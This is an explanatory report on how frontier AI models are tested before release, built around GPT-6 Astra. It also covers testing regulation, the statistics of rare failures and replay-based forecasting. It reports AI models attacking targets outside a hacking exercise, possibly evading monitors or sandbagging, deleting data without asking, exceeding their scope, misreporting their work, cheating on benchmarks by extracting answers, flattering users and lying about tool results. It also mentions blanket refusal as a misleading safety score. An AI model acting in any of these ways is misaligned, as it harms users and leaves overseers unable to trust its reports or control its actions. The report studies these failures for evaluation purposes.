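Independent testing depends not only on time and access but also on who chooses the tests, who publishes the results and who can stop the release. With Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models, designed a new test of its own. OpenAI published a summary of the results, including unflattering ones. OpenAI's leadership made the decision to release after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

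### GPT-6 Astra, from August to September 2026

OpenAI ranks dangerous abilities under its own Preparedness Framework. In hacking, a model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

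On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI described testing by government agencies and outside safety organisations as still to come.

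The general release began less than a month later. In between, OpenAI added its own version of ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on the public version, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built the internal version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that version, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

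On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, while also writing that it was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on those safeguards. By 3 September, when the rollout began and the system card came out, OpenAI was describing new rounds of automated attacks in the past tense, so it had apparently finished at least that part of the testing.

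OpenAI names five outside groups that tested Astra. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks; Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability; and Gray Swan, which tests how well models resist attacks.

| Tester | What it tested | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, research tasks, refusals | Pre-release versions, including one trained not to refuse, and two set-ups with safeguards |
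| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Closed environments without public internet access |
| Gray Swan | Whether instructions hidden in outside content can redirect the model | A version with safeguards switched on |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version, for three days, with fast access and visible reasoning on two of them |
| AISI | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, how easily people can monitor the model | Simulated environments and question-and-answer tests, in limited time |

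Most of these groups did not test exactly what customers received. A near-final version can differ from the final one, although OpenAI calls the version Apollo tested representative. SecureBio measured abilities with the product's safety filters off, and OpenAI ran many of its own tests the same way. This makes sense because filters can hide what the model would do if someone got past them. But customers use the model with the filters on, so a bad result in these tests doesn't show that the product is equally dangerous.

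The in-house and outside results also differed on attacks against well-protected targets, which matter for the Critical level. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra work with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had broken into a test version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours, it had broken into the official version. Because the targets were different, we can't tell whether Irregular would have found the same with more time. But an outsider who had seen only Irregular's results might well have rated Astra less dangerous than OpenAI did.

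AISI's results were the most worrying. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Nobody was harmed, because the targets were simulated too.

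When AISI wrote up its findings for the system card, it was still running experiments to learn how far Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake had influenced its behavior. AISI had also been unable to finish testing whether people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent. It had found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but hadn't directly tested whether Astra could do so.

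OpenAI knew about the simulated attacks when it released Astra and disclosed them in the system card. Analysts at Futurum Group were already discussing the finding around the time of the launch, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, so someone who first read about the attacks that day could easily but mistakenly conclude that the British government had discovered them too late.

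The company kept revising the system card after the release. On 9 September it added that the absence of failures in its alignment tests didn't prove that Astra was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it published results from updated alignment tests and corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. On 29 September it added an appendix on dots, the always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots are a new system built around an existing model, so tests of Astra in a chat window couldn't have covered everything about them.

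When OpenAI released Astra, AISI had not finished its planned testing, by its own account. OpenAI had reached the verdict that its own framework requires, but that is a weaker defence than it sounds, because OpenAI also writes the framework and can finish testing sooner by planning fewer tests. OpenAI was also still developing ways to measure how agents communicate with one another without being asked. None of its measurements covered agents working for the same user, although its staff had seen such agents contact each other.

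The release was also partly an experiment, most openly with the new monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools. OpenAI warned customers that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and said that it would keep adjusting it. The company could hardly learn how often the monitor would stop harmless work, such as an accountant's spreadsheet job, before customers used Astra for that work.

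A more serious open question was how often Astra would overstep its instructions in public use. OpenAI had replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff and found 34 cases, or 0.063 per cent, in which Astra took an action a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the number was 73. If Astra's rate held everywhere, a million tasks would produce about 630 such cases. OpenAI warns against treating the rate as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because outsiders use the model differently. OpenAI had good grounds to expect that Astra would overstep less often than Sol, but it could not know the actual rate until the public started using the model.

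OpenAI monitors its products in use more closely than most manufacturers do. A carmaker, for example, doesn't put an employee in every car, ready to brake. The monitoring gives customers some extra protection, but it also suggests that OpenAI isn't sure its systems will behave safely.

### Who can require a test

In the United States, the federal government can request but not require testing before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that this doesn't authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models.

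The White House finished the framework on 3 August, four days before OpenAI's first warning about Astra. It didn't release the document or say what measures testers would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The tests concern models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 10 September, a week after Astra's rollout began, CBS News reported that the framework was still not public, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether Astra's release, or any other company's, had followed it.

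The federal body that assesses new models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

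Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have little chance of telling who is right.

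British testers depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as of the companies. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, but dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the *Telegraph*. The White House and the two companies hadn't commented when Reuters published the story. AISI had tested Astra before its release in September, so either the request came after that testing or OpenAI shared the model despite it.

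The European Union goes further than the American government. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. But it doesn't require them to get official approval before release.

Some American states have laws that cover internal use, the stage that worries METR, but they require little. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks about every three months. According to Transformer's July article, a single adviser in a state office reviews the reports. The public never sees them, and the law sets no minimum standard for what they must contain. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical wording on internal use. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check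 whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make federal testing compulsory. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing the model or deploying it after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. By mid-November the bill had gone to two House committees.

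Thirty days would be ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra, and the NSA wouldn't need to keep a developer's goodwill. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace such a review. But the review would test abilities, such as whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk doesn't list among its subjects whether a model tends to break its limits when nobody asks it to, which is what AISI tested.

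The bill also puts its check at release, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI. If the NSA failed to finish a review in time, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from an agency that stalls, but if the agency had too few examiners, models would be released before their reviews were finished.

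## What it proves when a test finds nothing

A longer review would let testers run more trials, but a safety test proves much more when it finds a failure than when it finds none. If an agent deletes a stranger's files in one trial out of a thousand, the testers know it can do so. If it deletes nothing in a thousand trials, they know only that it doesn't do so often under test conditions.

A bad test result can be enough to stop a release, as it was for GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because the model exceeded its authorised scope and didn't always report its work accurately. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety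 evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* didn't identify. Because OpenAI had already seen the misbehaviour, and more of it than before, it didn't have to work out how often the model would misbehave in public.

The fault may have been a side effect of an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it stopped less often before finishing a job, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. A model that keeps going when it meets obstacles will finish more jobs, but it will probably also cross more limits. OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

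A bad result doesn't automatically stop a release. Seven weeks later, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, although its own tests had shown that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault resembles one of the two that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). To decide whether a known fault is tolerable, a company has to know how bad it is and how often it happens.

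### The rule of three

Suppose a system does some specified wrong thing in a share p of its uses, and testers run n trials that don't affect one another. Each trial has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean series is. Testers can therefore look for the rate at which a clean series would have only a 5 per cent chance:

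(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who run n trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, since if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such series would finish without a failure. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate could be far lower, or zero.

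Apollo Research ran one task 10,000 times on GPT-6 Astra. If that many trials are all clean, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each asked one question a week, that result would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 360,000 failures a week. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the ceiling to one in a million. To be confident of no more than one failure a week on average, they would need 3.6 billion, as many questions as those users would ask in three weeks.

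The same formula shows how easily testers can miss a rare failure. If the failure's true rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 trials is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. Testers would probably miss it, and it would then happen about 1,200 times in the first week of use.

Three million trials cost a modest amount if each is a short conversation. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra's output costs 40 dollars per million tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces. An answer of 500 tokens therefore costs two cents, and 3 million answers cost about 60,000 dollars. But an agent that produces half a million tokens on one task costs 20 dollars each time, so 3 million such tasks would cost 60 million dollars, not counting the cost of checking the results. Developers pay less than the list price to run their own models, but rare failures are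 still much more expensive to rule out for agents than for chatbots, and agents can do more damage.

When testers find failures, they can estimate the failure rate rather than only put an upper limit on it. OpenAI found 34 serious oversteps by GPT-6 Astra when it replayed 54,218 staff tasks, so the model's true rate on such tasks is probably between 0.04 and 0.09 per cent. A fault that never appeared in the replay could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 oversteps. If the two models were equally prone to overstep and the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. A test of this size can therefore show that one model is safer than another much more easily than it can show that either is safe.

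### What the trials have to be like

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent, the inputs resemble those in real use, and the person or program grading the results notices every failure.

Testers can easily overcount independent trials. If they ask 100 questions 100 times each, they have 10,000 runs, but if failure depends on the question, they have sampled only 100 questions. The ceiling on the failure rate is then closer to 3 per cent than to 0.03 per cent.

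OpenAI's own results show why a test's inputs matter. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Finding no cases in a hundred runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent, and finding none in a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12 per cent of runs. More runs of OpenAI's test would not have revealed this, because they would have limited the possible rate only in the situation the test set up.

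A developer can also make its test inputs less representative by training on them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the underlying cause. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Since retraining can change other behaviour, a developer that wants a strict ceiling for the new version has to restart its count from zero.

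Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out in the same collection that testers can't always predict how a group of agents will behave by testing each one alone, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Even if ten thousand trials of single agents find no problems, testers might therefore know little about how fifty agents will behave when working together.

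Missed failures raise the ceiling on the failure rate. If the grader has only a 50% chance of catching each failure, the ceiling doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the grader always misses one type of failure, the trials provide no evidence about that type. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, so a grader who read only its final reports would have marked some failures as successes.

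The first two assumptions don't hold for hostile users. They search for inputs that make a system fail, which ordinary users find only by accident. They also tell each other what works, so a wording that hardly anyone would type by chance might be tried thousands of times a day. Even without a special wording, they can repeat a request. If a forbidden request succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a person who makes it a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The failure rate among ordinary users is therefore the wrong measure for deliberate misuse. It is more useful to know how much time and skill a determined person needs to make the system fail.

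### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers had this problem long before language models existed. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same formula to programs that fly aircraft or control reactors. Designers of such systems traditionally aim for a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

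If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

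Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a program gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the strictest target. Chatbots have some of this advantage, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli warned that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. Testers can compare a flight computer's numerical output with the correct number, but a doctor may have to read a chatbot's medical advice.

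Other specialists reached less drastic conclusions. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014) showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore favors trying because engineers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

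Most chatbot failures don't need to be as rare as crashes caused by flight software. Getting the date of a battle wrong once in a thousand answers is a nuisance, and a few thousand trials can put an adequate upper limit on the rate of such errors. The old results matter for the few failures that would be intolerable even once, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon. No practical number of ordinary trials can show that such a failure will never happen in billions of uses.

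A developer that knows only a system's clean record also shouldn't expect that record to last much longer than it already has. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean trials, the chance is about one in two for the next 10,000 and about one in 120,000 for the next 1.2 billion. A real developer usually has reasons to start out more hopeful, such as experience with similar models, but it needs separate evidence for those reasons.

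AI companies often rely on several layers of safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse and a filter that checks its answers. If each of these two misses one dangerous request in a thousand, and they fail independently, only one in a million gets past both. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in aviation, where separate teams write versions of the same program so that one can compensate for another's failure. They argued that experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates, and said that experiments with several versions supported their doubts. If the same disguise gets a request past both the model and its filter, the combined failure rate could be close to one in a thousand.

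### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A refusal counts as a clean result whether the model was certain to refuse or nearly complied. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to use this difference. Models pick their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may succeed on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability.

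Suppose testers give each of two models 100 dangerous requests. For the first model, no request would succeed more than once in a billion attempts, while for the second, one of them would succeed once in 200. A test that tries each request once will almost certainly give both models a perfect score. Measuring the elicitation probabilities, meaning how often each request would succeed, would show that the second model is much closer to failing.

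The method concentrates on the worst requests, because most of the danger usually comes from them. It turns each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. According to the statistics of extreme values, the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a simple pattern:

log(share of requests scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

On a graph this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it. From 1,000 test requests, they can estimate the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed, and so roughly how bad the worst of 100,000 requests will be.

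To check this, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with the results from samples of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the prediction for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual result in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent across all the settings they tried.

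Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, since the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Underestimates are the most dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that used the whole distribution instead of the extremes.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's probabilities with little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they generated at least 100 answers to each request and checked them for a keyword that indicated success. They correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

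Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 10,000 trials to 1.2 billion questions a week is a jump of more than five. They expect the trend to hold that far but couldn't check, because generating so many requests would cost too much. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

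The method is therefore more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. If the line shows that a dangerous answer is likely within the first million uses, the developer has good reason to delay release even though every trial was clean. Attackers may still find requests unlike any in the sample when the line shows no danger. Testers can search deliberately for these, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss real weaknesses and turn up failures too rare to occur in practice.

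### Why ability tests give a lower bound

Tests of ability have the same asymmetry. If a model breaks into a practice computer, testers know that it can, but if it fails, it may either lack the ability or have been held back by a badly worded instruction, a missing tool or too little time. Testers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do elicitation, and they never know for certain that they have done enough.

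*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common kind of software flaw. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first test had therefore measured the scaffolding as much as the model.

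A danger rating can therefore go out of date after release even if the developer doesn't change the model, because customers and researchers keep building better tools for it. If the developer has published the weights, it can no longer restrict access to the model.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges and never broke into a fully protected target, Infobae reports. Even if the 15 challenges were a random sample of well-protected targets, failing all of them would be consistent with a success rate of up to 18 per cent on similar targets. The result also covers only the tools and time that Irregular gave the model. OpenAI's own experts, working on other targets, had got further with GPT-6 Astra than Irregular did.

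Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, conclude that evaluations based on observed behaviour can't establish upper bounds on a model's ability. They distinguish misuse from AI systems acting on their own. To assess misuse, testers only need to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it can do. In principle, they can do this if they are better equipped than the attackers, for instance with a version that was never trained to refuse. But they lose this advantage if someone steals that version, and Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current tests are thorough enough.

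A system acting on its own might use abilities that even the best human testers failed to bring out, so their results may be a poor guide to what it can do. It might also sandbag, or perform badly on purpose. Developers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability with further training, but only if they have examples of the skill to train on. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it probably couldn't catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

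Barnett and Thiergart also criticise the plan of watching for early warning signs. Developers often assume that a weaker form of a dangerous ability will show up well before the dangerous form, which gives them time to prepare safeguards. But the two forms might appear together, or the gap between them might be shorter than the time between two tests. Testers also can't look for a danger they haven't thought of.

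Failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it, but it can be strong evidence, depending on how hard the testers tried and how badly the model failed. If several expert teams with full access spend months trying and the model can't manage even the easy steps, it very probably can't do the whole task. If the model barely fails, the evidence is weaker, because a slightly better tool might be enough for it to succeed.

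METR used this kind of reasoning when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the trend, and METR noted no change in the model's design or training that would add to the risk, so it concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The argument needed a wide margin between what the model had shown and what would be dangerous. As models improve, that margin shrinks, and it matters more how well testers draw out what a model can do.

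### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with a fixed set of tasks and a model that tries hard, the result can depend on how the testers count. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model worked on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

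METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. By cheating it means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
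|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest result is about 24 times the lowest. If a company required extra safeguards for any model with a result above 50 hours, whether this model needed them would depend on how the testers treated cheating.

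None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that steals the answer to a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the loophole took some skill. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a highly capable model, which is why the interval for the middle result extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

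METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

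The cheating also reassured METR somewhat. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught incidents inside the company and reported them, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testers can't determine whether that has happened with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

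## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Tests that find no problems are evidence about public use only if the model behaves with the public as it did with the testers. It may not, for three reasons. The tests may cover too few situations, so nobody measures the behaviour that later causes trouble. Their inputs may be unlike what real users type. And the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI identify the same three weaknesses in the tests that AI companies usually run, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To address them, they propose trying out a new model on old conversations.

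### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

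The update scored well before release on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which wasn't the problem here. The company also gave the new version to a small number of real users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

Some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch had said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly name flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The company launched the model despite the unease of a few testers because its measured results were good, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

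The A/B test used real people with real questions, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so more trials wouldn't have helped. The training had a similar flaw. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A company that uses approval both to train a model and to test it will probably miss the cases where approval is a poor measure of quality.

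After withdrawing the update, OpenAI started adding tests for flattery to its release process. That closes one gap, but a list of tests can only cover faults that somebody has thought of. Human testers are useful partly because they don't work from a list, and OpenAI promised to let their judgement block a launch even when the metrics look good. This promise will be hard to keep, because a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to hold back a product that users seem to like.

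### Single questions and whole conversations

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a developer who calls a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The paper recommends deciding what to measure before building a test, because easily collected numbers often replace the ones that matter.

Refusal rates are the main example of a misleading safety score in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but leaves a person in crisis without any help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Ryan also reports that seemingly minor choices can change the results, such as whether questions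 are multiple-choice and how the testers arrange the options.

Many safety tests also consist of single messages, while people who want something harmful often approach it gradually. In Anthropic's words, a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In one of the paper's examples, described in the newspaper Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be well-meant, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for a lonely person with money.

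Anthropic's solution is to have a second AI model play the user. This simulated user reacts to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate, which is a much stricter standard than scoring single messages. If a model mishandled 1 per cent of messages at random, it would fail almost 10 per cent of ten-message conversations, even if the user never escalated.

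In tests about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages but in only 56 per cent of longer conversations. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6 and 86 per cent. The two kinds of test used different material, so length alone may not explain the drop. Still, the two models differed by only 1.4 percentage points on single messages, compared with 30 points in longer conversations.

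Anthropic also warns that AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour long answers or models from their own company. They may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI judges against human experts. Simulated users need a similar check, since a language model may not write much like a real swindler or person in distress.

### Replaying real conversations

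Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of inventing users. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed, and delete everything after each message. The new model then writes the next answer, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If 12 in 100,000 of these answers contain hateful content, for example, the researchers forecast the same rate in public use. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

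Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour concern content, such as extremism or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Flattery isn't on the list, although encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions are similar. The researchers also use a program to search the replayed answers for misbehaviour that isn't on the list, and it might have found the flattery of 2025.

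The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later improved the method and registered new forecasts, but didn't look at the real results until the new forecasts were final. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, which makes them weaker evidence.

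These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
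| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was most accurate in the first row, where it predicted almost exactly the threefold increase in lying about tools from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The last row covers calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched the web. The replay indicated that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

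Across the three releases, the replay method was good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on that test, so the scores could not show whether extremist content was becoming more or less common in use. The replay's lead was smaller when small changes were included, with 20 of 27 cases right against 16 for the older tests.

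Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the replay's correlation is about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

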